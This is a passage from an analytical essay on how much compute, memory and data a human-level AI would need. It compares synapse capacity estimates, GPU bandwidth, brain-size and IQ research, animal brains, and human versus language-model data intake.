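Counting synapses gives a far larger figure, 100 TB if each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses needs one byte. Byrnes's original estimate works out to only a thousandth of a bit per synapse, and his revised limit to a hundredth of a bit.

The best-known measurement of a synapse's capacity comes from the hippocampus, a part of the brain that forms new memories. *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (Bartol, Bromer and colleagues, 2015) used electron microscope images to reconstruct a block of rat hippocampus a few thousandths of a millimetre across, and measured the heads of its dendritic spines, the small knobs on a neuron's branches that receive most of the synapses in this tissue. A larger head generally means a stronger synapse.

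In a few places, one nerve fibre had made two synapses on the same branch. Both synapses had received the same signals, so any difference in their size showed how imprecisely the brain sets a synapse's strength. In 17 such pairs, the typical variation in head volume was about 8%, while heads across the whole sample differed in volume by a factor of 60. Bartol and colleagues calculated that about 26 distinguishable sizes fit into that range, and specifying one of 26 sizes takes 4.7 bits.

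"Distinguishable" is a weak standard here, because it means an ideal observer could tell two neighbouring sizes apart 69% of the time. Reading the stored value also takes many spikes, because a synapse often fails to release its chemical when a spike arrives. Bartol and colleagues calculated that averaging out this randomness takes between 145 and about 1,300 spikes, depending on how often the synapse fails. At one spike a second, that takes minutes, so the brain can't use the full precision of a single synapse in a passing thought, though it may get a similar precision by combining many synapses.

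Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, reanalysed the same block with a method that also accounts for how often each size occurs. They found 24 sizes and between 4.1 and 4.6 bits per synapse. Its results agree well with those of the old method, but the precision estimate is based on only ten pairs.

Capacity also differs between regions. *Shannon Information of Synaptic Weights Post Induction of Long-Term Potentiation* reports that synapses in the dentate gyrus, another part of the hippocampus, came in only five distinguishable sizes, or 2 bits. *Long-Term Potentiation Produces a Sustained Expansion of Synaptic Information Storage Capacity* reports that strong electrical stimulation, which makes synapses grow, raised this to 3 bits after half an hour and 2.7 bits after two hours. If all the synapses in a human brain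 were like those in one of these rat regions, their total capacity would be 25 to 59 TB, depending on the region. That is a large assumption, but the result is within a factor of four of the one-byte estimate.

Multiplying the bits per synapse by the number of synapses doesn't show how much a brain knows. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* distinguishes the information an ideal observer could read by inspecting every synapse from the information a network can store and reliably retrieve through its own activity. *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities* derives the information held by groups of connections in a simple model of memory and finds that the connections interact, so adding up the information in each one separately would give the wrong total.

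Byrnes has several explanations for why a brain might use so many synapses to store so little. The clearest concerns vision. An artificial network can store one edge detector and apply it everywhere in an image. He thinks the brain's primary visual cortex has hundreds of thousands of small patches that each handle a tiny part of the view, and each has to learn to find edges for itself. But visual cortex makes up only 18% of the neocortex, and he has no equally clear explanation for the rest. He suggests that a synapse also does calculations, so a fact used in a thousand calculations may need a thousand synapses. Groups of about ten neighbouring synapses may also act together as one connection.

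Cannell thinks a brain needs close to its full storage capacity. In *Brain Efficiency*, he argues that a learning machine has to store at least a record of what it has observed. He estimates that a person's compressed sensory experience comes to about 1e15 bits over a lifetime, which is roughly what he estimates the synapses can hold, and he doubts that this is a coincidence. But people forget most of what they see, so the match is weak evidence unless the brain uses the record for something other than recall. Spare capacity may help a learner weigh many possible explanations at once, which would account for some of the brain's capacity.

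### One card or a thousand

The table shows how many GPUs it would take to hold each amount and how often they could read all of it. It assumes gaming cards with 24 GB of memory and data-centre GPUs with 80 GB, each with a bandwidth of 1e12 bytes per second.

| What the program holds | Size | GPUs to hold it | Full reads per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's 2023 estimate | 10 GB | 1 gaming card | 100 |
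| Byrnes's 2024 limit | 100 GB | 5 gaming cards | 50 |
| 2 bits per synapse | 25 TB | 313 data-centre GPUs | about 12 |
| 4.7 bits per synapse | 59 TB | 735 data-centre GPUs | about 12 |
| 1 byte per synapse | 100 TB | 1,250 data-centre GPUs | about 12 |

In the first row, 1e12 bytes per second divided by 1e10 bytes gives 100 reads a second. In the last row, 1e14 bytes divided by 8e10 bytes per GPU gives 1,250 GPUs. Newer data-centre chips have more memory, so fewer would be enough.

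Byrnes says he has no tight argument that 100 full reads a second would allow human-speed thought, though he thinks it very likely. In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell estimates that one step of processing in the cortex takes about 10 milliseconds, the time needed to combine a few spikes and pass the result on. A single gaming card could therefore read all 10 GB once in each step, which supports Byrnes's view.

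The case for a single card is weaker at 100 GB, because that much data doesn't fit on a 24 GB card. The program would need several cards, or would have to keep most of its knowledge in the computer's slower main memory and load only what it was using onto the card. Byrnes still says the correction hardly affects his conclusions, because he had already left plenty of room for error.

Human memory may work a little like that second arrangement. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes imagines a man who looks at a painting and can't say what it reminds him of until a friend mentions a drawing she made in eighth grade. If his brain searched all his knowledge several times a second, he wouldn't have needed the hint. Byrnes concludes that most of a person's knowledge is probably dormant at any moment, until an active thought leads to it. A program built this way would need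 less bandwidth than the table implies. It might also need fewer GPUs, because dormant knowledge could be kept on cheap storage. How well this would work depends on how often the program had to fetch something it had not already loaded.

Other people who count synapses also arrive at about a thousand GPUs. In the comments under Byrnes's post, an engineer who works on chips for running AI models assumed 68 trillion synapses at one byte each. By his estimate, 17 GPUs running at full speed could do the arithmetic, or about 48 allowing for inefficiency, but storing the values would take about 960. He put the cost at perhaps $50 million, which he called easily affordable for an AI company. Cannell also estimates about 1,000 GPUs in *Brain Efficiency*. He thinks one GPU from 2021 could do the arithmetic for a brain-sized network but has less than a thousandth of the memory needed.

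### Whether compression costs arithmetic

Cannell accepts that the brain's true information capacity is probably much smaller than 1e14 bytes, so his objection doesn't depend on people knowing more than Byrnes thinks. He argues that a compact program is slow, and that an efficient circuit therefore has to be much larger than the information in it.

He gives an example from computer graphics. A small neural network can store a three-dimensional scene in its parameters, but finding the colour of a single point requires a calculation with every parameter. A tree or lookup table of the same scene is far larger, but a program can find the point in a few steps. On this view, the brain is like the lookup table, and compressing its contents into 10 GB would save memory but make each thought take far more arithmetic.

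Mixture-of-experts language models already make this trade. Such a model consists partly of many small networks and runs only a few of them on each token, so it takes up more memory than an ordinary model of similar ability but does less arithmetic per token. This shows that extra memory can reduce the arithmetic needed, but not that it can reduce it enough for one GPU to do the work of a thousand.

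Byrnes replies that bulky storage doesn't seem to save the brain any arithmetic. If it did, the brain should need far fewer operations per thought than GPT-3, which stores its knowledge compactly. He again compares a pass through GPT-3 with a 0.3-second thought in a tenth of the cortex. At 1e14 FLOP/s for the whole cortex, the thought takes 3e12 FLOP, about ten times the 3e11 he counts for the pass.

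The pass and the thought take roughly the same amount of compute if we use Cannell's higher figure for the pass and a lower estimate of 3e11 FLOP for the thought. Neither set of figures gives the brain a large advantage, so Byrnes has the stronger argument on this point.

Cannell also replies that the brain's language areas are equivalent to a model much larger than GPT-3 that learned from perhaps a hundredth of the text. Compared with a model of that size, the brain would look efficient. Byrnes doesn't believe GPT-3 was held back by its size. He thinks people's main advantage over AI is "not knowing how to do a task, and then figuring it out", and he attributes this more to how people learn than to how much they have stored. He grants that the opposite view is reasonable.

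He lowered his probabilities a little after hearing Cannell's criticism. One way he says he could be wrong by a factor of a thousand or more is that his argument about memory is confused and AGI will need 10 to 100 TB after all.

### Fetching from separate memory

The brain stores and uses what it knows in the same place. A synapse's strength is the stored value, and a spike uses that value as it passes through the synapse, with no separate step to fetch it. In a GPU, most of the memory is on separate chips a few centimetres from the circuits that do the arithmetic, and the numbers stored there must be moved to those circuits before they can be used. Engineers call the resulting delay the von Neumann bottleneck.

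GPUs have made the imbalance worse over time. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* quotes Cannell as writing that GPUs of about 2022 can do up to 1e15 operations a second but fetch only about 1e12 bytes a second. Such a chip has to use each byte it fetches about a thousand times to keep its arithmetic circuits busy.

When a chip trains a language model, it can apply each parameter it fetches from memory to thousands of tokens at once. A single mind thinking one thought after another uses a parameter once, then needs a different one. If each operation requires a new byte, an RTX 4090 performs only about 1e12 operations a second, or about 1% of its advertised speed.

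Cannell estimates that a brain-sized network needs 100 gaming cards. About 1e14 spikes reach synapses every second, and reading one byte for each takes 1e14 bytes per second, which is the combined bandwidth of 100 cards. The estimate already assumes that the program skips every synapse that receives no spike. But 100 cards hold only 2.4 TB in total and the synapses take up 100 TB, so storage would determine the number of cards unless most of the synapses were kept on slower devices.

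A program that couldn't skip silent synapses would need much more bandwidth. It would have to read all 100 TB for each of the brain's 10-millisecond steps, or 1e16 bytes per second. At the per-GPU bandwidth in the table, that would take 10,000 GPUs, well beyond a modest cluster. A cluster of 1,250 would run the same program at about an eighth of human speed.

Moving the data also takes energy. *Brain Efficiency* estimates that moving 1e15 bits across 3 centimetres of wire uses about 3,000 joules. Doing this 100 times a second would draw 300 kilowatts, about 15,000 times the power of a brain. The brain avoids this because it sends only the neurons' signals over long distances, and it has only one neuron for about every 10,000 connections.

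Cannell therefore expects AI hardware to become more like the brain. Neuromorphic chips, which put memory and processing in the same place, could in principle remove the bottleneck, and he expects that these chips and better software will eventually let a brain-sized program run on about 10 watts. This is a forecast about future hardware, whereas Byrnes's claim is about cards that people already own.

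Byrnes doesn't think energy matters much to the argument. He points out that a computer using a thousand times the brain's 20 watts would use about $2 of electricity an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. At the same rate, Cannell's 300 kilowatts would cost $30 an hour, which is less than many experts charge.

Running many minds at once takes far less hardware per mind, because a thousand copies of the same program can share each fetch, just as the tokens do in training. *Brain Efficiency* estimates that the 1,000 GPUs needed to hold one brain-sized network could run about 1,000 copies of it, using a kilowatt or less per copy. If Cannell is right about memory, a company with a large cluster would need about one GPU per mind, but a person with a single gaming card couldn't run even one.

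## Whether exceptional experts need exceptional brains

The figures so far for operations and memory describe an average brain, but the argument is about the best experts. If their brains were much larger or had many more connections, a program would need more hardware to match them. Only a large difference would matter, because the estimates already range from a tenth of a GPU to more than a thousand GPUs, and a brain twice the usual size would only double them.

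### Brain size and test scores

Since the early 1800s, scientists have asked whether people with bigger brains are more intelligent. For most of that time they had to estimate brain size from head measurements, until MRI scanners let them measure living brains from the late 1980s. *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022) combined results from 194 samples, totalling 26,764 people. Among healthy people, the correlation between brain volume and IQ was 0.24, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Squaring this correlation shows that brain volume is associated with about 6% of the variation in IQ.

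Earlier estimates of the correlation were higher. The first MRI study, in 1991, reported 0.51 for a group of 20 male students, and a 2017 reanalysis estimated 0.40. Pietschnig and colleagues tried 432 defensible ways of choosing and combining the studies, and got correlations from 0.10 to 0.37. Better intelligence tests gave higher correlations. But published correlations were higher than unpublished ones, and two methods of allowing for missing studies lowered the estimate to about 0.2.

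In *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?*, Nave, Jung and colleagues (2019) avoided the problem of unpublished results by announcing their analysis in advance and running it on one large sample, 13,608 British adults in a health database called the UK Biobank. After adjusting for sex, age, height and genetic ancestry, they found a correlation of 0.19 between brain volume and test scores, with brain volume accounting for about 2% of the variation in scores. The test was crude, with 13 questions in two minutes, and correcting for its unreliability raises the correlation to about 0.25. A longer set of tests gives a similar figure. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* combines four tests into one score, and the review *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* reports a correlation of 0.276 in 18,426 people from that database.

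A leading scientist with an IQ of 145 is likely to have a brain roughly 7% larger than average. That score is three standard deviations above average, and about one person in 740 reaches it. With a correlation of 0.24, people at that level have brains about 0.7 standard deviations larger than average. The results of Nave and colleagues imply that a standard deviation is about 150 cubic centimetres, so the difference is around 100 cubic centimetres. With a correlation of 0.40, the difference would still be only 12% of a typical brain.

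Size also can't explain much of the gap in ability. In the same data, an extra 100 cubic centimetres of brain volume goes with a score 0.14 standard deviations higher. At that rate, a gap of three standard deviations would take more than 2,000 extra cubic centimetres, which is more than the volume of a whole brain. Men's and women's brains also differ considerably in average size, yet their average scores differ little or not at all.

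None of this research covered leading scientists as a group, and an IQ test doesn't measure the ability to found a new field. Nave and colleagues also note that the link between brain volume and scores seems weaker, or absent, among people with extreme values, though their sample included few such people. Volume is also only a proxy for the brain's hardware. Pietschnig and colleagues doubt that neuron numbers explain why some people are more intelligent than others, but nobody can count the neurons or synapses of a living person. An expert's brain might have a better arrangement of connections, or more of them in the same space. Only the extra connections would take more compute to run, and there is no sign of the tenfold or hundredfold difference that would change the conclusion about a modest cluster.

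### Einstein's brain

Collectors in Europe and Russia began preserving the brains of eminent scientists and artists in the 1830s. Early attempts to find the source of their talent revealed little, according to *Genes, Cells and Brain Areas of Intelligence*. The most famous specimen is Albert Einstein's brain, which a pathologist removed after his death in 1955. It weighed about 1,230 grams, somewhat less than the average for a man. Later researchers reported that one of four small regions examined had unusually many glial cells per neuron, and that parts of the surface had an unusual shape.

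Researchers can't determine what makes a great physicist from Einstein's brain alone. Every brain is unusual in some respect, so measuring enough features of one will turn up something odd. The study of glial cells compared his brain with those of 11 other men. Even a real difference could be a result of his work or age instead of a cause of his ability.

His case counts a little against the idea that great science needs an especially large brain, because a single exception is enough to refute it. But he died at 76 and brains shrink with age, so his was probably heavier when he did his best work.

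### Living with less brain

Some people manage with much less brain tissue than usual. Surgeons treat certain severe epilepsies by removing or disconnecting one hemisphere of the brain, usually in childhood. Most patients can walk and talk afterwards, although they have a weak hand and lose half of their field of view. Margaret Pulsifer and colleagues at Johns Hopkins followed 71 such children and reported in 2004 that the operation itself usually changed intelligence little. IQ scores changed by less than 15 points in 34 of the 53 children they could compare before and after surgery.

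However, many of the children scored well below average both before and after surgery. Their disease had often harmed the remaining hemisphere too, and the removed one already worked badly, so losing it did less harm than losing a healthy one would. Some patients have done better, including a man whom Aaron Smith and Oscar Sugar described in 1975. Surgeons had removed his left hemisphere when he was five, and 21 years later his language and intelligence were above normal.

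"Half a brain" is also a slight exaggeration, because the operation spares the cerebellum, which contains most of the brain's neurons. The evidence suggests that about half of the usual cortex is enough to learn and support ordinary adult thinking, and occasionally somewhat better. It doesn't show that half a cortex is enough for first-rate science. At most, this would halve the compute an AI builder needs.

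In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), the independent writer Gwern Branwen treats such cases as part of the larger puzzle of why human brains seem to have so much more capacity than they need. He adds that injuries that lower general intelligence, as opposed to particular skills, are surprisingly hard to find. He favours the explanation that the extra capacity helps people to learn, though he thinks it is unlikely to be right. If it is right, a trained mind might run on much less hardware than it took to train.

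Far more dramatic claims come from cases of hydrocephalus, in which fluid builds up in the brain's inner cavities and presses the tissue against the skull. Around 1980, the British paediatrician John Lorber described a university student with an IQ of 126 and a degree in mathematics whose scan seemed to show only a thin layer of cortex. Lorber guessed that the student's brain weighed between 50 and 150 grams, which would mean that a person can earn a mathematics degree with about a tenth of the usual brain tissue.

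There are good reasons to doubt Lorber's account. He described the case in talks and to a journalist, but never published full measurements that others could check. Scanners of that period gave coarse images, which made it hard to tell missing tissue from compressed tissue. When fluid builds up slowly, it can stretch and compress the brain without killing most of the neurons, so a thin layer may contain far more cells than its volume suggests. Doctors documented a similar case much better in 2007. A 44-year-old French civil servant had enormous fluid-filled cavities in his brain, and he had a job and a family, but his IQ was 75. His case doesn't support the idea that expert thought needs only a tenth of the brain's hardware.

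### Other species

Comparisons between species cover a much wider range of brain sizes. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel dissolved brain tissue, counted the cell nuclei in a sample, and estimated that the human brain has about 86 billion neurons (rounded up to 100 billion in the estimates in earlier sections). Her count is roughly what one would expect for a primate with a brain this large, so in a 2012 paper that Branwen cites, she calls the human brain a scaled-up primate brain, remarkable but not extraordinary.

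A chimpanzee's brain is a little under a third the size of a person's and has the same major parts. Branwen writes that chimpanzees often seem competitive with some humans in intelligence and ingenuity. That is true of some tasks, but no chimpanzee has done science. Either the threefold increase in size accounts for most of this gap, or something else does, such as language and the culture passed on through it.

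If ability depended mainly on size, a small error in estimating the hardware needed could matter a lot. A machine with a third of the necessary capacity might be closer in ability to a chimpanzee than to a physicist who thinks slowly. This is a bigger worry for the claim that one gaming card is enough than for the claim that a modest cluster is, since someone with a thousand GPUs can easily triple the size of a program that needs only a few.

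Brain size alone is not enough. An African elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person, but nearly all of the extra neurons are in its cerebellum, and its cortex has only about a third as many as a human cortex. The long-finned pilot whale has about twice as many cortical neurons as people do, but its way of life gives it little opportunity to use tools, so we can't tell from its behavior whether such a brain could learn engineering.

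Birds provide the best evidence that other brain designs can be more efficient. A raven's brain weighs about 14 grams, a hundredth of a human's, yet ravens and parrots solve some problems about as well as apes do. Branwen also cites a finding that birds' neurons use about a third as much glucose as mammals' do.

Part of this advantage has no value for software, because it comes from birds packing more neurons into each gram of brain. A raven's brain is nearly 30 times lighter than a chimpanzee's but has only about 13 times fewer neurons (about 2 billion, compared with an estimated 28 billion). That is still a large advantage if the two animals are comparable, which researchers have shown only for particular tasks.

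### One draw from billions

The evidence on brain size suggests that the best experts are rare results of a common design, so producing a system as capable as von Neumann may require training many that fall short. This selection objection could defeat the claim that training such a system takes little compute, but not the claim that running it takes little.

We can estimate how much the objection could raise the compute requirement by starting from the earlier figure of 6e22 FLOP for twenty years of a brain that performs 1e14 FLOP/s. The table shows the average amount of training needed to get one success when each training run is an independent draw. It assumes a thousand data-centre GPUs running at full speed, 1e18 FLOP/s in total.

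| How often a run succeeds | Total FLOP | Time on a thousand GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Every time | 6e22 | 17 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6e25 | 2 years |
| 1 in a million | 6e28 | 1,900 years |
| 1 in 8 billion | 5e32 | 15 million years |

A builder could eventually produce the equal of an ordinary good expert, who is one in a thousand, by repeatedly training models from scratch. Producing the equal of von Neumann would require a more efficient search method than this.

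The usual reply is that a builder with one excellent program can easily make a thousand copies, whereas nobody could copy von Neumann's skills. Copying does reduce the effort per expert, but somebody still has to find the first program. The copies would also have the same weaknesses as the original, so a thousand of them would be less useful than a thousand different scientists of equal ability.

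Copying helps with the search itself if the builder can copy a program partway through its training. Suppose success depends on three stages of learning, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of going exceptionally well. All three would go exceptionally well for only one person in a billion. A builder could instead train a thousand versions through the first stage, keep the best, make a thousand copies of it for the second stage, and do the same for the third. If each stage takes a third of the training, the whole search takes as much compute as a thousand full runs, or about two years in the table. This can't be done with people, because nobody can copy a promising ten-year-old. But it works only if tests at each stage can identify the version that will do best later, and the builder may not know how to write a test on which a future von Neumann would stand out.

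Exceptional brains may not be lucky draws. Nave and colleagues cite estimates that about 80% of the variation in cognitive performance is associated with genetic differences. In an artificial learner, the nearest equivalent to those differences would be settings that the programmer chooses before training, such as the network's layout and learning rate. A builder who found good settings could reuse them without repeating the search. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes expects that a small team could find adequate settings by trial and error.

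This seems the best answer to the objection, though the 80% describes ordinary differences in test scores within the populations studied. It may not hold for the achievements of one extraordinary person, which also depended on his teachers, his colleagues and the problems open in his day. Current AI systems give the answer some further support. Branwen points out that the performance of artificial networks improves smoothly and reliably as they grow, which would be odd if the result of each training run depended largely on luck. However, that regularity is in average prediction error, and networks with the same average could still differ a good deal in rare scientific talent.

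### Chess and science

Paul Christiano's comparison between chess programs and insects suggests that doing science may also require much less than a human brain. Byrnes checked this comparison using the number of parameters in a chess network and the number of synapses in a honey bee's brain, but counting operations gives a less clear-cut result.

AlphaZero, the DeepMind program whose design Byrnes had in mind, examined about 60,000 chess positions a second. Its network applies most of its parameters to each of the 64 squares, so one position takes billions of operations and the whole search takes about 1e14 FLOP/s. Applying Carlsmith's assumptions about the human brain to a honey bee's billion synapses gives between 1e8 and 1e11 FLOP/s. On these estimates, AlphaZero used at least a thousand times as much compute as the bee's brain, and about as much as Byrnes allows for a human brain.

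AlphaZero was far stronger than it needed to be to beat people, though. In 2020, hippke, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, estimated that the modern chess program Stockfish would play at the level of former world champion Garry Kasparov on a 100-megahertz desktop computer from 1994. That computer does at most about 1e8 operations a second, which is the bottom of the range for the bee. So Christiano's claim holds for an efficient program, though not for every program that plays superhuman chess.

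A brain can do very badly at a task it didn't evolve for, such as chess. Kasparov had about a hundred thousand times as many synapses as a bee, but almost none of them helped him calculate moves. If science were the same, a mind with a raven's 2 billion neurons might be more than enough for it. Scaling Carlsmith's estimate of 1e15 FLOP/s for the human brain down by the number of neurons gives about 2e13 FLOP/s, a quarter of what a gaming card can do.

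But science probably uses much more of the brain than chess does. The rules of chess fit on a page, both players can see everything that matters, and the game ends with a clear result. A scientist has to know many facts, decide which questions are worth asking, and interpret experiments that go wrong for reasons nobody foresaw. People use language, vision, memory and planning to do this. Byrnes also doubts that a very different design would do far better. When he reads proposals for one, he tends to think either that the brain already works that way or that "the thing that human brains do is a better design".

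Chess is also unusually easy to practise. AlphaZero learned from about 44 million games against itself, which it could play in hours because a computer can apply the rules perfectly with almost no computation. Most of biology and physics has no such simulator. Mathematics and programming come closer, since a computer can check a formal proof or test a piece of code. If very small programs ever outperform human experts at research, those are the fields where it is most likely to happen first.

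## How much data a person learns from

The fourth premise of the argument is that a lifetime contains a modest amount of data. Even a great physicist learns from only one lifetime of experience, with about the same number of waking hours as a mediocre one. Whether that is a modest amount of data depends on whether one counts words or visual input. By adulthood a person has encountered tens of thousands of times fewer words than a leading language model, but by the age of four, a child's eyes may already have taken in as many bytes as all the text on the internet.

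### Words heard and read

At 2,000 words an hour for 16 waking hours a day, a person takes in 32,000 words a day, 11.7 million a year and 210 million by the age of 18. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is 280 million tokens, somewhat more than the 200 million Patel estimates in *The data black hole at the center of AI*.

Recordings suggest that his hourly rate is too high for small children. In 2017, Jill Gilkerson and colleagues published word counts from day-long recordings made by small devices in children's clothing. *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models* (2023) cites this study for a range of 2 million to 7 million words a year, which would be 36 million to 126 million over 18 years. But the study covered only the first few years of life, and older children also get words from lessons and books.

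*Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) gives rough upper and lower bounds on how many words a person hears or reads by age 20. A child surrounded by talk hears about a million words a month, or some 200 million in total. Reading two or three books a week adds about 10 million words a year, which could bring a keen reader's total to 400 million. Children in places where adults talk to them much less may hear only 100,000 words a month, or about 30 million in total.

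Experts read more than this, but not enough to close the gap. Expertise is popularly said to take about ten thousand hours of practice. Someone who spent all those hours reading at 250 words a minute would read another 150 million words.

The table shows how many times more text a frontier model is trained on than each kind of person encounters. It gives this ratio for two training sets, one near the bottom of Patel's range of tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens and one much larger.

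| Person | Words | Model trained on 10 trillion tokens | Model trained on 200 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hears little speech, reads nothing, to age 20 | 30 million | 250,000 times more | 5 million times more |
| Patel's average person, to age 18 | 210 million | 36,000 | 710,000 |
| Keen reader, to age 20 | 400 million | 19,000 | 380,000 |
| Keen reader plus 10,000 hours of study | 550 million | 14,000 | 270,000 |

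Patel calls the gap "close to a million fold", which is the top of the range for his average person. The bottom is below 40,000-fold. The gap has grown since 2023, when the training sets that Frank compared with children held between 0.5 and 3.6 trillion tokens.

Some of the extra text gives models broader knowledge than any person has. A frontier model learns dozens of languages, along with law, medicine and the plots of thousands of television programmes. If this breadth accounted for a factor of 100, as Byrnes guessed for GPT-3, a 36,000-fold gap would shrink to 360-fold. Patel counters that models remain slow learners even after they have acquired the breadth. He writes that an educated person can pick up a new programming language without a hundred professors, while AI companies pay hundreds of specialists to write examples for each skill they want to add.

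Patel's examples from practice also suggest that people learn from far less data than models do. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Even adding 16 years of watching how things move, Patel estimates that the total is at least three to four orders of magnitude less than the data Waymo and Tesla have needed for their self-driving cars. A student might try a textbook problem once or twice, whereas a common training method has a model attempt each problem hundreds or thousands of times. An expert who worked through a problem every ten minutes for 10,000 hours would finish only 60,000 problems.

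### Bytes through the senses

The deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun thinks that counting words leaves out most of what a child learns from. Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, gives one version of his calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and each eye has a million nerve fibres, each carrying 10 bytes a second. The total is about 1e15 bytes, some 50 times as much as the text in the biggest language models' training data. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports a more cautious version, in which the child has seen about 1e14 bytes, roughly the size of all the text on the internet. The same arithmetic gives this lower figure if each fibre carries one byte a second.

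The estimate is much higher if we measure the signal earlier, in the eye itself. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that a cone, one of the cells that detect colour and fine detail, can transmit about 270 bits a second, so the 6 million cones in one eye could send 1.6 gigabits a second. The optic nerve carries at most about 100 megabits a second, so the retina compresses the signal at least tenfold before it leaves the eye.

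Zheng and Meister found by far the smallest figure, 10 bits a second for behaviour. A fast typist strikes 10 keys a second, and each letter carries only about one bit because English is so predictable. A memory champion who learned the order of a shuffled pack of cards in under 13 seconds took in about 18 bits a second. Reading reaches 28 to 45 bits a second.

The next table converts all these rates into total bytes by age 18, assuming 16 waking hours a day. For comparison, 10 to 200 trillion tokens of training text are 2e13 to 4e14 bytes, at two bytes a token.

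| What one counts | Bytes by age 18 |
|---|---|
| Signals from the cones of both eyes | 1.5e17 |
| Both optic nerves at full capacity | 1e16 |
| LeCun's cautious rate | 8e14 |
| Patel's estimate of sensory tokens, at two bytes each | 2e10 to 1e12 |
| Behaviour at 10 bits a second | 5e8 |
| 210 million words, at 5 bits each | 1e8 |

The estimates for cones and nerves measure raw signal, including signal that repeats. Someone who sits at a desk for an hour sends nearly the same picture to the brain thousands of times. Video software would store that scene once and then record only the changes. Branwen, in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, calls the raw rate meaningless for this reason. He adds that attempts to measure the content of an image usually give a few hundred or a few thousand tokens.

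Patel estimates that tens to hundreds of billions of sensory tokens remain after this kind of compression. He doesn't explain how he got this figure, but a person who saw a new picture every waking second, at 256 tokens per picture, would take in about 100 billion tokens by the age of 18. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens would then have had only 100 times as much data as a person.

LeCun accepts that video is redundant, but he thinks a system that learns by predicting what comes next needs that redundancy. He is partly right, because a system can predict that a ball rolling behind a sofa will come out the other side only if it has learned that objects persist. But it learns much less from the thousandth ball than from the first, so the value of video can't rise in proportion to its bytes.

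Zheng and Meister argue that the rate of 10 bits a second also limits how much anyone can learn. They answer the objection that people absorb a great deal without noticing by citing an experiment in which scientists raised kittens among vertical stripes. The kittens' visual cortex partly reorganised to match the stripes. Zheng and Meister calculate that even perfect adaptation would take only about 2 bits, because the cortex would only have to learn that lines always fall within a 40-degree range instead of the full 180.

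That answer doesn't go far enough, because telling apart several thousand kinds of object must take many more bits than learning one range of angles. A learner can also need far more data than it keeps. Estimating the odds of a biased coin to three decimal places takes about a million tosses, though the answer fits in 10 bits. A child might similarly need an enormous amount of visual data to learn a few facts about how the world looks. So the amount of useful data could lie anywhere between the bottom of the table and Patel's estimate, or even somewhat above it, and arithmetic alone won't narrow the range.

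### Learning without sight or hearing

People who have never seen are mostly not much slower to learn, which is evidence against the idea that people need so few words because they take in so much data through their eyes. Nicholas Saunderson lost his sight to smallpox at about the age of one. In 1711 he became Lucasian Professor of Mathematics at Cambridge, Newton's old post, and his lectures included optics. In the 1980s, Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied how blind children learn words for seeing. One blind girl had worked out a sensible meaning for "look" without being able to see. When they asked her to "look up", she reached upwards with her hands, whereas blindfolded sighted children tilted their heads.

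LeCun, quoted in IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, says blind children learn through touch. A forum post, *Data and “tokens” a 30 year old human “trains” on*, generously counts 4 million touch receptors at 8 bits a second each. That comes to 4 megabytes a second, twice LeCun's cautious figure for both eyes. But nearly all of it must be the steady pressure of clothes and chairs, and a hand can't explore a mountain or a crowd. If touch can still replace sight, the number of bytes matters much less than what they convey about the world.

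Evidence from deaf people is more mixed. Patel argues that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words and still become generally intelligent, but he cites no studies. His premise about word intake doesn't hold for all deaf people. A deaf child whose parents sign learns a full language by sight, and signers express ideas at about the same pace as speakers, so such a child may miss little except overheard talk.

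More than nine in ten deaf children have hearing parents, and some of them get very little language of any kind for years. In 2002, Rachel Mayberry and colleagues compared deaf adults who had all learned American Sign Language late, at school. Those who had heard and spoken English before losing their hearing did well on a test of sign grammar. Those who were born deaf and had little language in early childhood did badly, even after decades of signing. Having little language early in life had made it harder to learn a language later.

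Limited language can also affect reasoning about other people. Nicaraguan Sign Language arose among deaf schoolchildren from the late 1970s, and its first users had few signs for thoughts and beliefs. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas found that these signers, by then in their twenties, were worse than younger signers at predicting what someone with a mistaken belief would do. Two years later they had learned more signs for mental states, and most did better. Deaf people as a group score close to the hearing average on puzzles that need no words. This fits Branwen's remark that deaf and blind people often keep normal fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) even where their language suffers.

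A blind child with talkative parents lacks vision, the largest sensory stream, but can still become a professor of mathematics. A deaf child without language still receives terabytes of visual data, yet may suffer lasting harm from missing a few million words or signs. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that raw sensory data make up for the missing text.

Helen Keller, the best-known deafblind person, lost her sight and hearing to an illness at 19 months. She was nearly seven when Anne Sullivan began to spell words into her hand, and she graduated from Radcliffe College at 24. But she had seen and heard normally for a year and a half, and one remarkable person shows only what is possible. People who are deafblind from birth might be a better test, but the conditions that cause deafblindness often damage the brain as well.

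### Experience that people choose or make themselves

Another possible explanation for the gap is that people choose their examples and so learn more from each one. Suppose a learner has to find the point, somewhere between one and a million, at which a rule changes. If it chooses which numbers to test, it can halve the range each time and finish in about 20 tests, but if it is given numbers at random, it may need about a million. AI researchers call choosing examples in this way active learning, and Branwen grants that its advantage could in theory account for the whole difference between people and machines.

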